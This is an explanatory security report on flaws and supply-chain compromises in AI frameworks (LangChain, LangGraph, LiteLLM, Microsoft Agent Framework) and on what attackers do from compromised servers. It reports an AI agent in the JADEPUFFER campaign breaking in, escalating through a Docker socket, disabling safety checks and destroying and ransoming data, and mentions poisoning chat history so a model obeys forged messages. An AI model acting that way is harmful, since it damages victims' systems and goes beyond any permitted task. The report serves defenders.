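LangChain has changed its guidance on the default list. An earlier version of *load*, its documentation for these functions, described the list as safe for simple data such as messages and documents. The current version describes the same list as unsafe for untrusted data and recommends that developers who must load such data permit only chat messages. A code example further down the page still labels the default list "recommended".

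In May 2026, LangChain disclosed that some of its older functions did not use the narrower list. OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026) describes this flaw, CVE-2026-44843, and a way for an attacker's data to avoid the new escaping. The attack worked only on applications that accepted structured data from outsiders, did not reduce it to a simple form such as plain text, and passed it to one of three functions that later reloaded it. All three had been on the December list of affected uses.

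An attacker could realistically poison the chat history with a message that appeared to come from the model or the developer. LangChain would store it with the genuine messages, and if the application later included it in a prompt, the model might act on it. LangChain is retiring the three functions instead of continuing to repair them.

### LangGraph's checkpoints

LangGraph saves an agent's state at each step in a checkpoint, so that the agent can continue later. It normally uses msgpack, a compact binary format. OSV's *GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5* (2025) describes a flaw, CVE-2025-64439, in what happened when msgpack failed:

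1. An attacker gets an application to save malicious data in a checkpoint.
2. The same checkpoint contains an invalid Unicode character, which msgpack cannot store.
3. LangGraph switches to a JSON format that can describe Python objects.
4. The next time the agent runs, LangGraph loads the checkpoint and calls the Python function named in the attacker's data.

LangGraph did not limit which functions the data could name. The advisory's demonstration confirmed code execution by running an operating-system command that wrote a file to disk. The flaw scores only 7.4 under a newer version of CVSS, partly because it is rated as requiring some existing access and particular conditions. Version 3.0.0 of LangGraph's checkpoint package introduced a list of permitted objects and stopped saving checkpoints in the JSON format.

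*From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026) showed that a msgpack checkpoint could also name any Python function for LangGraph to call (CVE-2026-28277). GCVE's *GHSA-g48c-2wqr-h844* describes an attacker who first gains privileged access to the checkpoint store, which would already be a serious breach.

Porat found an attack that didn't need that access. LangGraph can store checkpoints in SQLite, a small database, and applications can search them with a filter. LangGraph inserted part of the filter directly into the database query, so an attacker who controlled the filter could change the query and add a fake checkpoint to its results. LangGraph then loaded the fake checkpoint and ran the attacker's code, although nobody had written anything to the database. The attack worked only on applications that used SQLite and let users control the filter. LangGraph fixed the query in December 2025, which stopped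 this attack, and released the msgpack fix in March 2026. According to GCVE, the msgpack fix relies on a list of permitted objects, with a strict mode that stays off after an upgrade until operators turn it on through an environment variable.

Porat wrote on 11 June that loading LangGraph's JSON format did not lead to code execution. Five days later, OSV's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) reported that it could do so if an attacker had altered the stored checkpoints. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2573* (2026) adds that LangGraph's developers knew of no attacks and no practical way to carry one out.

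| Flaw | Package | Fixed in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-64439 | langgraph-checkpoint | 3.0.0 | OSV |
| CVE-2025-68664 | langchain-core | 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 | MITRE |
| CVE-2025-68665 | @langchain/core (JavaScript) | 0.3.80 and 1.1.8 | GCVE |
| CVE-2026-28277 | langgraph-checkpoint | 4.0.1, with strict mode on | Porat, GCVE |
| CVE-2026-44843 | langchain-core | 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 | OSV |
| CVE-2026-48775 | langgraph-checkpoint | 4.1.1 | OSV |

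Upgrading does not rewrite data saved by an older version. LangGraph's fixes for its JSON format restrict loading, so they also protect old checkpoints. Old msgpack checkpoints get the same protection only if the operator turns on strict mode. LangChain escapes data when saving it, so a malicious reply stored before the upgrade remains unescaped. The stricter defaults limit what that reply can do, but a developer who re-enables environment secrets when loading an old cache or chat history could expose those secrets.

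## Malicious releases of framework packages

A framework's source code can be sound while the copy that developers install is malicious. Most developers download frameworks from a package index, a public site that stores released versions of software, instead of building them from source. Python's main index is the Python Package Index (PyPI). An attacker who can publish to an index under a framework's name can run code on the machines of people who install the package, without needing an exposed endpoint or a model that obeys injected text. This happened to LiteLLM in March 2026 and to Microsoft's Agent Framework in November 2026.

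### How a release reaches a developer

A release normally passes through four places, and an attacker can find useful credentials in each.

| Place | What happens there | Credentials present |
|---|---|---|
| Source repository | Developers store the code and mark a version for release with a tag, a label on one state of the code | Developers' accounts and access tokens |
| Build system | Automated jobs test the code, package it and upload it | Publishing tokens, repository tokens and sometimes cloud credentials |
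| Package index | The index stores the package and offers it for download | Maintainers' accounts |
| User's computer or build system | An installer downloads the package and any others it depends on | Model provider keys, cloud credentials, SSH keys and database passwords |

Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) describes how attackers used stolen credentials to release a malicious version of Trivy, a security scanner, on 19 March. They created a new tag that automatically triggered the project's usual release process, which sent the malicious build to several download sites.

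An attacker who has a publishing token can also upload a malicious package straight to the index, bypassing the repository and the build system. Reviewing the repository does not reveal the malicious code, because it is only in the uploaded package.

### The Agent Framework compromise

Microsoft Agent Framework is an open-source framework for building agents. Its `agent-framework` package on PyPI mainly installs the framework's other packages and gets about 41,000 downloads a week. According to *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), an analysis for the security company Wiz, someone uploaded version 1.26.1 containing a credential stealer at 20:35 UTC on 17 November. Version 1.26.2, with a modified stealer, followed at 21:08.

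PyPI quarantined both versions, which stopped people from downloading them. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* says the exposure ended at roughly 21:20, while Read states only that both versions were gone by 21:30. The attack therefore lasted between 45 and 55 minutes. The last safe version before the attack was 1.26.0.

Nobody has publicly established how the attacker got permission to publish. The repository had no tag or release for 1.26.1, and its main branch did not contain the malicious code. Microsoft normally publishes each version as a wheel (a ready-to-install archive) and a source archive, along with a matching version of the framework's core package. Version 1.26.1 had only a wheel and still relied on the core package from 1.26.0. Read concludes that the attacker may have built it elsewhere and uploaded it directly.

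KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) found only one public comment from Microsoft by 22 November, in which the company said it had made some repositories private while it investigated. The Register suggested that someone had taken over an administrator's account on GitHub, which hosts the repositories, but no one has confirmed this.

### Code that runs whenever Python starts

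A Python package's code normally runs when a program imports it. The malicious releases could run code without being imported because they included a startup hook, a file that makes Python run code each time it starts.

Python keeps installed packages in a directory called `site-packages`. At startup it reads every file there whose name ends in `.pth`. These files are meant to list other directories where Python should look for modules, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with `import`. The attacker added a `.pth` file with a line that loaded the stealer.

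The stealer therefore ran when a developer used pip, Python's standard installer, or started a test suite or an unrelated Python program in the same environment, even if they never used the package itself. KBY Technologies relays a warning from the security company JFrog that uninstalling the package with pip starts Python and so runs the stealer again. Applications kept working normally because the malicious versions installed the genuine core package.

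The hook was called `agent_framework_meta.pth` in the first version and `af_runtime_diag.pth` in the second, so searching for only one name can miss an infected machine.

### What the stealer collected

The stealer copied environment variables whose names contained words such as TOKEN, SECRET or OPENAI, and looked for similar values in up to 300 other running processes. It also read files that hold credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud, Git, Docker and Hugging Face, among others.

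The stealer also tried to obtain new credentials. Azure can give a machine its own identity, so programs on the machine can request access tokens without storing a password. The stealer requested tokens for 12 Azure resources, including Key Vault, which stores secrets. Version 1.26.2 added requests for identity tokens from GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service. An attacker can exchange such a token for access to a company's Azure account if the account trusts the build job.

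The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026) quotes a warning from the security company SafeDep that replacing stored secrets does not cover these newly issued tokens. Some of the requests may have failed. According to KBY Technologies, JFrog found that the request for Azure DevOps, Azure's build service, was malformed.

Build systems were particularly exposed because many reinstall packages for every job. A project that specified "1.26 or later" would have automatically installed a malicious version.

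The number of victims was probably small. At its average rate, the package would have been downloaded about 180 times in those 45 minutes, and some of those downloads would have been of older versions. The stealer sent its data to a free web service that stores a limited number of requests, and Read confirmed that the service captured at most 50. Several of those could have come from one machine, since the stealer ran at every start. But a single request from a build server could contain the keys to a company's cloud account.

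### The LiteLLM compromise

Attackers had used the same kind of startup hook against LiteLLM eight months earlier. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious versions were 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, and the first appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. The malicious code in 1.82.7 was in the gateway's code and ran only when a program used that part of the package. Version 1.82.8, uploaded 13 minutes later, also had the startup hook, a `.pth` file.

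Besides stealing credentials, this malware installed a program that regularly checked for further code from the attackers. If the malware found credentials for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across a group of machines, it tried to install itself on every machine in the group. Removing the LiteLLM package would have left these installations in place.

A bug in the malware led to its discovery. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, explains in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the hook started a second Python process, which triggered the hook again, and so on until the machine crashed. (The Agent Framework stealer set a marker that prevented such a loop.) FutureSearch's engineer had installed this version of LiteLLM unintentionally, as a dependency of an MCP plugin in the code editor Cursor.

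The maintainers put the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI carried out the quarantine itself and did not receive its first report of malware until 79 minutes after the upload. People downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times in that period.

Unlike Microsoft, LiteLLM has explained how it believes the attackers got in. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, trace the attack to the compromised Trivy scanner:

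1. LiteLLM's build system used Trivy to check for security problems, without fixing which version it used.
2. After the attack on Trivy, the build system ran a compromised copy.
3. All the build steps shared one environment, which contained long-lived tokens for publishing LiteLLM, so the scanner could read them.
4. The attackers used the stolen credentials to upload their own versions to PyPI.

Datadog Security Labs links both attacks to a campaign by a group called TeamPCP, which used credentials stolen from one project to break into the next. LiteLLM replaced its credentials, paused releases and published a clean version, 1.83.0, on 30 March.

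### What each precaution would have prevented

**Version pinning** means specifying the exact version of a package to install. A developer who had pinned LiteLLM to 1.82.6 or `agent-framework` to 1.26.0 would not have received the malicious code. LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected because it used pinned versions. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations were unpinned and fetched the latest version.

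The pins have to include indirect dependencies, or a case like FutureSearch's can still occur. Developers can pin these with a lock file, which records the exact version of every package an application needs. Pinning does not protect someone who updates the pin during an attack.

**Hash checking** makes the installer reject any file that has changed since the developer recorded its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. It would have added little protection against the LiteLLM and Agent Framework attacks, because the attackers published new version numbers, which an exact pin already excludes. A developer who created a lock file during either attack could have recorded the malicious file's hash as the correct one.

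Pinning a hash matters more when an attacker alters an existing release. The Trivy attackers redirected 76 of the 77 tags for one of the project's GitHub Actions components to malicious code. A build that pinned one of those tags would have run the malicious code under the same version name. Pinning the commit hash, which identifies the exact state of the code, would have prevented this.

**Delayed adoption**, also called a dependency cooldown, makes the installer ignore very recent releases. A three-day delay would have prevented both compromises, since PyPI quarantined the packages within hours. The developer doesn't need to recognise malware, but somebody else has to find it during the delay.

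One objection to waiting is that if everyone did it, nobody would discover the malware. FutureSearch did find the LiteLLM malware by being hit by it, but security companies also scan new packages without using them in real applications, and PyPI works with researchers who do this regularly. A bigger weakness is that malware could stay inactive until the delay has passed.

**Short-lived publishing credentials** reduce the value of a stolen token. With PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, a project's build system obtains a temporary token for each release instead of storing a permanent one. If LiteLLM had used this system, the scanner would not have found a permanent PyPI token in the shared environment. LiteLLM has since adopted it.

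Temporary tokens do not protect a build system that an attacker already controls. StepSecurity, a company that monitors build systems, reports that attackers published 84 malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a web development project, and that they extracted a token from the memory of a running build machine. LiteLLM's decision to run security scans and publishing in separate environments addresses this risk, because a compromised scanner should no longer be able to reach the publishing job.

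It is unclear whether temporary credentials would have stopped the Agent Framework attack. They would have helped if the attacker stole a permanent token, but perhaps not if the attacker controlled an administrator's account. In a similar earlier incident, in May, attackers uploaded three malicious versions of Microsoft's `durabletask` package. StepSecurity attributes that attack to compromised publishing credentials. Wiz has not linked the two incidents.

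The `durabletask` attack also shows the limits of trusting a well-known publisher, since a legitimate account can publish a malicious release, as the SANS Internet Storm Center points out. Trusted Publishers can attach an attestation, a signed record of how a release was published. Users can check this record to see whether a release came from the project's usual process.

### When to wait and when to patch

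Delaying every update would also delay security fixes. An operator who waits three days to install a fix for a Langflow flaw leaves the server vulnerable for those three days, and attackers can exploit a flaw soon after it becomes public. Pinning has the same drawback if nobody updates the pins.

PyPI recommends combining a delay with a scanner for known vulnerabilities, so that security fixes can skip the delay. Dependabot and Renovate, which propose dependency updates, make this exception by default. Developers can also override the delay manually for a single package.

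This is a sensible default because most framework releases are not malicious, whereas an exploited flaw in a publicly accessible server is a known danger. Operators of such servers should install the fix at once. Waiting a few days to install a routine feature update does little harm.

The decision is harder when a flaw is serious but nobody is known to have exploited it. If the flaw is in a server endpoint, the operator can block outside access while waiting. Blocking access works less well against prompt injection, which can reach the agent through a legitimate user.

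Operators who delay updates can sometimes still install a security fix before the vulnerability is disclosed. Langflow released version 1.13.0 six days before IBM disclosed the login bypass that it fixed. An operator who waits three days before installing new releases could have installed it before the disclosure.

An operator who skips the delay should install the exact version named in the security advisory, rather than the newest one, and check that the project's repository has a matching release. LiteLLM 1.82.8 and `agent-framework` 1.26.1 would both have failed that check. The malicious Trivy release would have passed because the attackers had created its tag in the real repository.

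## What attackers do from a compromised framework server

An attacker who can run code on a framework server has the same access as the framework, whether the code arrived through an endpoint, a model's output or a malicious package. Some attackers only want the machine's computing power. Others use the server to get into other systems, and how far they get depends largely on what the operator has connected to it.

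### What the server can reach

Attackers often check the server's environment variables first. Operators commonly use these variables to give a framework its model provider keys, cloud keys and database passwords, and code running in the server's process can read them all at once.

Visual builders and gateways also have their own database, which can hold user accounts, saved flows and credentials for connected services. The software may encrypt those credentials, but it has to decrypt them to use them, so an attacker who controls the server can usually decrypt them too.

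The server can also connect to machines that outsiders can't. A company might never change the default password on its file store because the store accepts connections only from the internal network. An attacker who controls a server on that network can log in with that password.

The two main forms of cloud permissions are access keys and roles. An access key is a piece of text that works from any computer until someone cancels it, unless the owner has restricted where it can be used. A role gives programs on one machine temporary credentials instead, as Azure's machine identities do. Roles protect against someone who finds an old settings file, but an attacker running code on the machine can request the credentials just as the framework does.

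If the framework runs in a container, the attacker may be able to reach the host as well, sometimes just by sending requests to Docker.

### JADEPUFFER's first campaign

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what the security company Sysdig considers the first ransomware attack carried out entirely by an AI agent. Ransomware makes a victim's data unusable, normally by encrypting it, so that the attacker can demand payment. Sysdig calls the attacker JADEPUFFER.

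The agent got into an internet-facing server through CVE-2025-3248, the flaw in Langflow's code-checking endpoint. It ran more than 600 scripts, all through the same endpoint. The first identified the machine and searched it for model provider keys, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and cloud credentials, including those of several Chinese providers. The agent also copied credentials and user records out of Langflow's own database, reviewed the copies and deleted them.

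The agent then scanned the internal network for databases, file stores and other services, and tried default passwords on them. One of them, a file store called MinIO that companies run on their own machines, accepted the default username and password. The agent listed the stored files, which included backups and machine learning data, and downloaded two whose names suggested they held credentials. One contained an access key and its secret. Before moving on, the agent set up a scheduled job on the Langflow server that contacted the attacker every 30 minutes.

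The main target was a different machine, a company's production server running a MySQL database and Nacos. Nacos is a service from Alibaba that stores settings for other programs, such as the addresses of their databases. The agent logged in to MySQL as root, the account with full control of the database.

The agent tried a login bypass from 2021 against Nacos and attempted to forge a login token with a signing key that has been public since 2020. The forgery failed because this server's operator had changed the key. But the agent already controlled the database where Nacos stored its accounts, so it added an administrator account there.

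The agent then spent about eight minutes testing whether MySQL could read the host's files, apparently looking for a way out of the database's container. It then encrypted all 1,342 configuration items in Nacos with MySQL's own encryption function, deleted the originals and their history, and put a ransom note in a new database table. Then it deleted whole databases. According to a comment in one of its scripts, the data had already been backed up to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence that the data had been stolen.

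Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the settings even by paying, because the agent generated a random encryption key, printed it once and never stored it. This may be slightly too strong, since an agent that reads its scripts' output would have seen the key, and its operator might have kept a log. But an attacker who wanted to sell the key probably wouldn't have relied on that output or a log to preserve it.

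### The Docker socket and ENCFORGE

JADEPUFFER returned to the same Langflow server in July, soon after Sysdig published its findings, and used the same flaw to get in. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) links the two campaigns through the contact address in the ransom notes. This time the agent found that it could use the Docker socket from inside Langflow's container.

Docker normally runs with full control of the host and does not check why a program requests a container. A program that can reach the Docker socket can therefore request a second container with high privileges and the host's entire disk attached, then use it to read or change any file on the host. Clark treats access to the socket as equivalent to root access on the host.

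The attacker does not need a flaw in Docker for this. Some operators deliberately connect the socket to a container so that an application can start other containers, perhaps as sandboxes for code. According to Clark, Langflow has no legitimate reason to create containers, so connecting the socket to a Langflow server adds a serious risk and no obvious benefit.

The agent's goal was to use the socket to install ENCFORGE, a ransomware program that looks for about 180 file types. Many are formats for trained models, training data and the indexes that AI applications use to search documents. The program's help text suggests adding further formats, such as a file type used to adapt a model to a particular task, so the focus on AI was probably deliberate.

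ENCFORGE is also a more practical tool for extortion than the scripts from the first campaign. It encrypts its file-encryption key with a public key built into the program, so an attacker who holds the matching private key can restore the files of a victim who pays. ENCFORGE has no code for sending data over a network, so the attacker cannot use it to steal files and threaten to publish them.

Clark estimates that if a company has no recent backup of a specialised model, rebuilding it would cost between $75,000 and $500,000 in computing and staff time, and more if the training data were lost too. A trained model is a set of files, so a copy that the server cannot reach would survive the attack.

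ENCFORGE probably never ran on this server. The agent tried to download it into the container, but the download failed, and the agent confirmed that the file wasn't there. It had probably left out the dot at the start of the file's name on the attacker's server. The agent then wrote a series of scripts to transfer the file from the container to the host, fixing errors in each one, and had a working escape method in less than six minutes. But the scripts had no file to transfer unless it had reached the container some other way.

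If that is what happened, the agent solved a harder problem than the one it missed. It would still have controlled the host and could have used it to read other containers' files or install something else.

### How much the agent did alone

Sysdig's best-documented evidence of autonomy comes from the first campaign, when the new Nacos administrator account did not work. Clark gives the following times.

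| Time (UTC) | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 19:34:24 | Added the administrator account to Nacos's database |
| 19:34:36 | Tried to log in and failed |
| 19:34:48 | Tried Nacos's default login and began preparing a simpler password |
| 19:35:07 | Deleted the account and created it again, with a different method of encoding the password |
| 19:35:18 | Logged in |

The correction came 31 seconds after the failed login. Nacos stores an encoded form of each password, and Clark thinks the first script may have stored a blank value because the program it called to encode the password had failed. The second script encoded the password itself. It also changed the password, so the successful login does not show which change fixed the problem or whether the agent had correctly identified the cause.

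But a fixed script could not have made this correction unless its author had anticipated the error, and few people could write 15 lines of working code in that time. Someone pasting error messages into a chatbot might have managed it once, but the same thing happened repeatedly. When MinIO replied in an unexpected format, the next script could read that format. When MySQL blocked the deletion of a database because other data depended on it, the next script switched off the check responsible.

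The other evidence is weaker.

- **Comments in the code.** The scripts contained explanations of what they were doing and why, including which databases were the most valuable to delete. People rarely add such comments to code they will use once, but language models often do. This suggests that a model wrote the scripts. It doesn't rule out a person reading and approving them.
- **A response to planted text.** The target contained some ordinary written text, and the agent did something that made sense only if it had understood it. That would be strong evidence, but Clark does not reveal the text or what the agent did.
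- **The Bitcoin address.** The ransom note used an address that appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's documentation. A model could have reproduced it from its training data. The address also belongs to an active wallet, though, so the operator may have supplied it, and Sysdig cannot tell which.

A person was more involved than some early coverage suggested. Сизов (2026), in *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини*, relays an interview in which Clark told the news site CyberScoop that a human had set up and directed the operation, provided its servers and chosen the victim. The same person or an associate had supplied the database credentials, which came from an earlier break-in. Sysdig's original article had listed their origin as unknown. Silicon Canals cites TechCrunch's view that calling the attack fully autonomous was an overstatement.

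Clark later explained that the agent had been stealing the OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini keys that Sysdig had mentioned. Sysdig's mention of those keys had also led some coverage to suggest that several models ran the attack. Nobody outside the operation is known to have identified the model behind it.

Aaron Walton, of the security company Expel, also emphasised the human role. He thought the operator looked unskilled because the attack stored no decryption key and gave no Bitcoin address for payment, according to *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026). The ransom note did contain an address, but if the model made it up, any payment would have gone to a stranger, which would still support Walton's point.

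It is fair to call the agent's technical work autonomous, but not the operation as a whole. An important reason is that the agent received the database credentials in advance. Finding a way into a well-chosen company's database is often the hardest part of such an attack.

### Signs that the Langflow server was a decoy

Several details in the first article suggest that the Langflow server was a honeypot, although the article does not call it one. Clark writes that the agent saved the stolen credentials file "inside the jail", where Sysdig logged it, and that the text the agent responded to was "planted". The server was also still vulnerable when the attacker returned in July, although Sysdig had by then studied the first attack closely enough to publish it. A real owner would probably have patched the server or taken it offline. Sysdig had used honeypots to watch attacks on a different Langflow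 flaw in March, according to SecuriTricks' *CVE-2026-33017* (2026).

If the server was a decoy, Sysdig may have put the MinIO store and the credentials there as bait. The searches would then show what this attacker looks for, but not how often a real Langflow server has a Docker socket in its container or a file store with a default password next to it.

The MySQL server seems to have belonged to a real company, since Clark calls it a production server and removes customer-related names from the scripts. But it accepted connections from the internet, and the password had come from elsewhere, so the agent could have attacked it from almost any computer. The Langflow server gave the attacker a machine to work from, which helps hide an attack's origin, but there is no evidence that it opened a path to the database. JADEPUFFER is therefore a weaker example of a framework flaw spreading into a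 company's network than it first appears.

WatchGuard's *Ransomware* entry on JADEPUFFER says that most public knowledge of the attacker comes from Sysdig. Microsoft, which calls the attacker Storm-3168, has since provided a separate account. In *Storm-3168*, Weizman and Mudi (2026) describe an attack on a customer's resources in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The attacker had taken over two service principals, which are accounts that programs use to sign in to Azure.

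According to The Hacker News' *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (2026), the attack took place in early June and lasted about 18 hours. The attackers used one of two accounts mainly to look around, making more than 300 read requests in nearly 16 hours. They used the other to collect credentials and destroy resources, making more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts in about seven minutes. Most of those attempts succeeded, but every attempt to delete an Azure SQL database failed because the requests specified an Azure API version that did not support the operation.

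This damage was possible because the second account had permission to delete data. The case adds to the evidence that JADEPUFFER is a real and destructive attacker, but it is not evidence about Langflow, because The Hacker News traces the damage to the service principals and not to a framework server.

### From a Langflow server to an AWS account

An attacker on a framework server can use a stolen key to get into a cloud account within minutes. *NATS-as-C2* (Clark, 2026) describes a May 2026 case that began with CVE-2026-33017, the flaw in Langflow's endpoint for public flows.

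The attacker first probed the Langflow server at 09:09 UTC and was running code on it three minutes later. That code copied the server's environment variables, which included an access key for Amazon Web Services (AWS). At 09:21 the attacker used the key to find out which AWS account it belonged to. For about the next four hours, the attacker tried the key on many services, including file storage, virtual machines, billing records and user permissions.

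The attacker was particularly interested in Bedrock, Amazon's model service. Clark reports attempts to run models on it but does not say that any succeeded. Using someone else's account to run models is called LLMjacking. The account's owner pays for the usage, and the attacker can sell the access or use it to run more attacks.

The key worked from the attacker's own computer, with no need for a network connection between Langflow and AWS. Closing the hole in Langflow at 09:13 would therefore not have stopped the attacker from using the key at 09:21. Only cancelling the key, or limiting where it could be used, would have done so. The possible damage depended on the permissions that the account's owner had given the key. The response at 09:21 showed only that the key was live, since AWS answers that request even for keys with no other permissions.

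At 14:03 the attacker came back to the Langflow server to add it to a botnet, a group of machines under one attacker's control. The botnet's program, KeyHunter, searches sites where developers share code snippets, such as CodePen and JSFiddle, for keys left in the code. It then tests whether any AWS or model provider keys still work. The infected machines receive their tasks through NATS, a messaging system that companies normally use to connect their own programs.

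The attacker's own NATS server rejected the program's status messages because its account lacked permission to send them, and a second version of the program crashed because it could not reserve enough memory. The attacker also tried to escape from the container using DirtyPipe and DirtyCreds, two known attacks on the Linux kernel, but Clark describes these only as attempts.

This server may also have been a honeypot. Sysdig saw both the commands run on the server and the later use of the stolen key in AWS, which would be easiest if Sysdig had planted the key. The nine minutes between the theft and the key's first use are still informative, because an attacker who did not suspect a decoy would have acted the same way on a real server.

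### Attacks on LiteLLM gateways

Microsoft (2026) investigated a break-in at a LiteLLM gateway in which the attackers stole credentials and got from the gateway to its database. Microsoft thinks they probably combined a command-execution flaw in LiteLLM with a flaw in Starlette, a web library, that let them bypass the login.

1. The attackers read the environment of the gateway's process and looked for keys, passwords and tokens.
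2. They sent what they found to their own servers, trying three different download tools in turn in case the company's network blocked one.
3. They took the database's address and password from the same environment and logged in to it from the gateway. The database ran separately, on Azure.
4. They copied the tables that contain the gateway's model settings and its virtual keys.

The attackers extended the break-in beyond the gateway using the database password and the network connection that the gateway needs to do its job. A firewall that allowed only the gateway to reach the database would not have helped, because their requests came from the gateway.

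The copied records could include provider keys as well as virtual ones. Attackers can do more harm with a provider key because it works directly with the provider, bypassing the gateway's limits. Encrypting the provider keys in the database would not have protected them if the attackers had already taken the encryption key from the gateway's environment.

The attackers also used the server to mine cryptocurrency, after removing other attackers' mining software from its scheduled tasks. They disguised their programs as ordinary system services and added an SSH key so they could log in again. Mining is easier to notice than a copied password because it keeps the processor busy. An operator who only deletes the miner could leave the attackers with working keys.

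The same investigation covered RAGFlow, a related application that answers questions from a company's documents. Attackers changed its code so that whenever an administrator entered a new provider key, RAGFlow sent them a copy. Replacing a stolen key is the usual response, but doing so through the infected server would have given the attackers the new key too. The change could survive a restart because RAGFlow loaded it each time it started.

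Kestra is a server that runs automated workflows. After getting in, the attackers found a Docker socket and, unlike JADEPUFFER, used it to read the settings of the other containers on the machine, including their environment variables. From Kestra, they could read a password that the operator had given to a separate application. This method needs no privileged container and changes nothing on the host, so a defender who watches only for new containers would miss it.

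Microsoft also noticed that some of the attackers' scripts were unusually tidy, with explanatory comments and careful error handling. Sysdig used similar features as evidence that a model wrote JADEPUFFER's scripts. Microsoft drew no conclusion about who or what wrote the scripts it found, which seems right without other evidence.

A gateway can also have cloud permissions through a role. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a case from the security company Darktrace in which attackers mined cryptocurrency on an AWS machine called "LiteLLM-Proxy". The machine's role gave it access to Bedrock, so code running there could have used Bedrock models without finding a key. The mining was the only confirmed damage. Darktrace saw suspicious activity involving AWS identities the next day but could not confirm a connection, according to Security Buzz's *Cryptomining on AI Gateway Shows Cloud Risks Moving Into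 AI Stack*.

### MuddyWater's use of Langflow

The attackers in these cases mostly wanted money. Governments may also be interested in these servers, since MuddyWater, a spying group that researchers link to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security, has reportedly used Langflow. There is much less evidence of what MuddyWater did with the servers.

Researchers learned some of MuddyWater's recent methods from servers the group had carelessly left open, which Ctrl-Alt-Intel's *MuddyWater Exposed* (2026) examined. According to SOC Prime's *MuddyWater Exposed* (2026), investigators obtained the files from a rented server in the Netherlands, including three programs for controlling infected machines. SecuriTricks' *MuddyWater Exposed* (2026) reports that the group had targeted organisations in Israel, Jordan, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates, Portugal and the United States, and quickly adopted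 publicly available exploits.

*MuddyWater-Style Hackers Scan 12,000 Systems Before Hitting Middle East Critical Sectors* lists the Langflow flaw, CVE-2025-34291, as one of five that attackers with methods like MuddyWater's used for scanning and initial access. Another was the n8n sandbox flaw from December 2025. The confirmed victims were in aviation, energy and government in Egypt, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. The attackers also guessed passwords for Outlook's web version as a separate way in.

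VPNCentral's *MuddyWater-style campaign scanned 12,000 systems before hitting Middle East critical sectors* also identifies the attackers only tentatively, describing an overlap with methods that researchers associate with the group. Neither source connects a particular victim to the Langflow flaw, so it is unclear which key, account or network connection, if any, the attackers used to get from a Langflow server into an organisation.

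The flaw is also an odd choice for an attack that starts with mass scanning. A scan can find Langflow servers, but the attackers would still have had to get a logged-in user to open a hostile page. A spying group that has chosen its targets could do this, but it would be slow across 12,000 systems, most of which were probably running other software.

CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which supports the claim that someone has exploited it. If MuddyWater did, it could have reached the wider network in few steps, since this attack also works on Langflow servers inside a private network.

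## How many servers are exposed and how fast they are attacked

Attackers can find Langflow servers without scanning the internet themselves. Companies such as Censys and FOFA continuously connect to public internet addresses, record the responses and let customers search the results. Researchers use the same search engines to count exposed servers, so the method's weaknesses also affect the published counts.

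### How a scan identifies a server

For *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) used FOFA to look for 15 kinds of LLM software. For each one, they listed features visible over the network, such as the default port (the numbered channel on which a server accepts connections), the web page's title and text in the server's responses. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine, normally uses port 11434, and its responses can include the words "Ollama is running". The researchers refined their searches against known servers and checked some results by hand.

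A match shows that something at that address responded as the product would, but not whether an attacker could get in. A fully patched server that requires a password can still match because its login page has the product's name on it. Some matches are not real deployments. VulnCheck's Langflow honeypots, for instance, run actual vulnerable copies of Langflow, so a scan cannot distinguish them from a company's vulnerable server.

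A search can also count one machine many times. Hou and colleagues found 6,206 services under a single domain name on two IP addresses, which they attribute to automated hosting. Counts can be too low as well, because a search based on default ports and titles can miss a server whose operator has changed them.

### The 2025 baseline

By 20 April 2025, Hou and colleagues had found 320,102 publicly accessible services. Nearly half, 155,423, were Ollama servers. Most of the others were chat interfaces, programs for running models, and general tools such as Jupyter Notebook, in which people write and run Python in a browser.

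Few of the 15 products that the study calls frameworks are for building applications, and the study omits Langflow and Flowise. Some of the servers may have nothing to do with language models, since FastAPI, which accounts for 4,526 of them, is a general library for web services. The total is best read as an early estimate for self-hosted AI software as a whole.

The researchers then tested whether these services required a login. They sampled enough of each product's servers for a margin of error of five percentage points, then sent requests without credentials to the endpoints in the product's documentation. The table gives the results for some of the larger groups.

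| Software | Servers found | Servers sampled | Responded without credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama (runs models) | 155,423 | 384 | 80.5% |
| Open WebUI (chat interface) | 37,242 | 381 | 0.5% |
| Jupyter Notebook (runs Python) | 24,531 | 379 | 14.0% |
| ComfyUI (visual editor, mainly for images) | 15,219 | 375 | 11.2% |
| Gradio (web demonstrations) | 9,729 | 370 | 16.2% |
| vLLM (runs models) | 6,077 | 362 | 2.8% |

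If the Ollama sample was representative, about 125,000 Ollama servers were answering requests from strangers. Ollama does not require authentication by default, which probably explains most of the difference between it and Open WebUI. The low figures are harder to interpret because a server may not respond if its operator has exposed only the web page and not the endpoints behind it.

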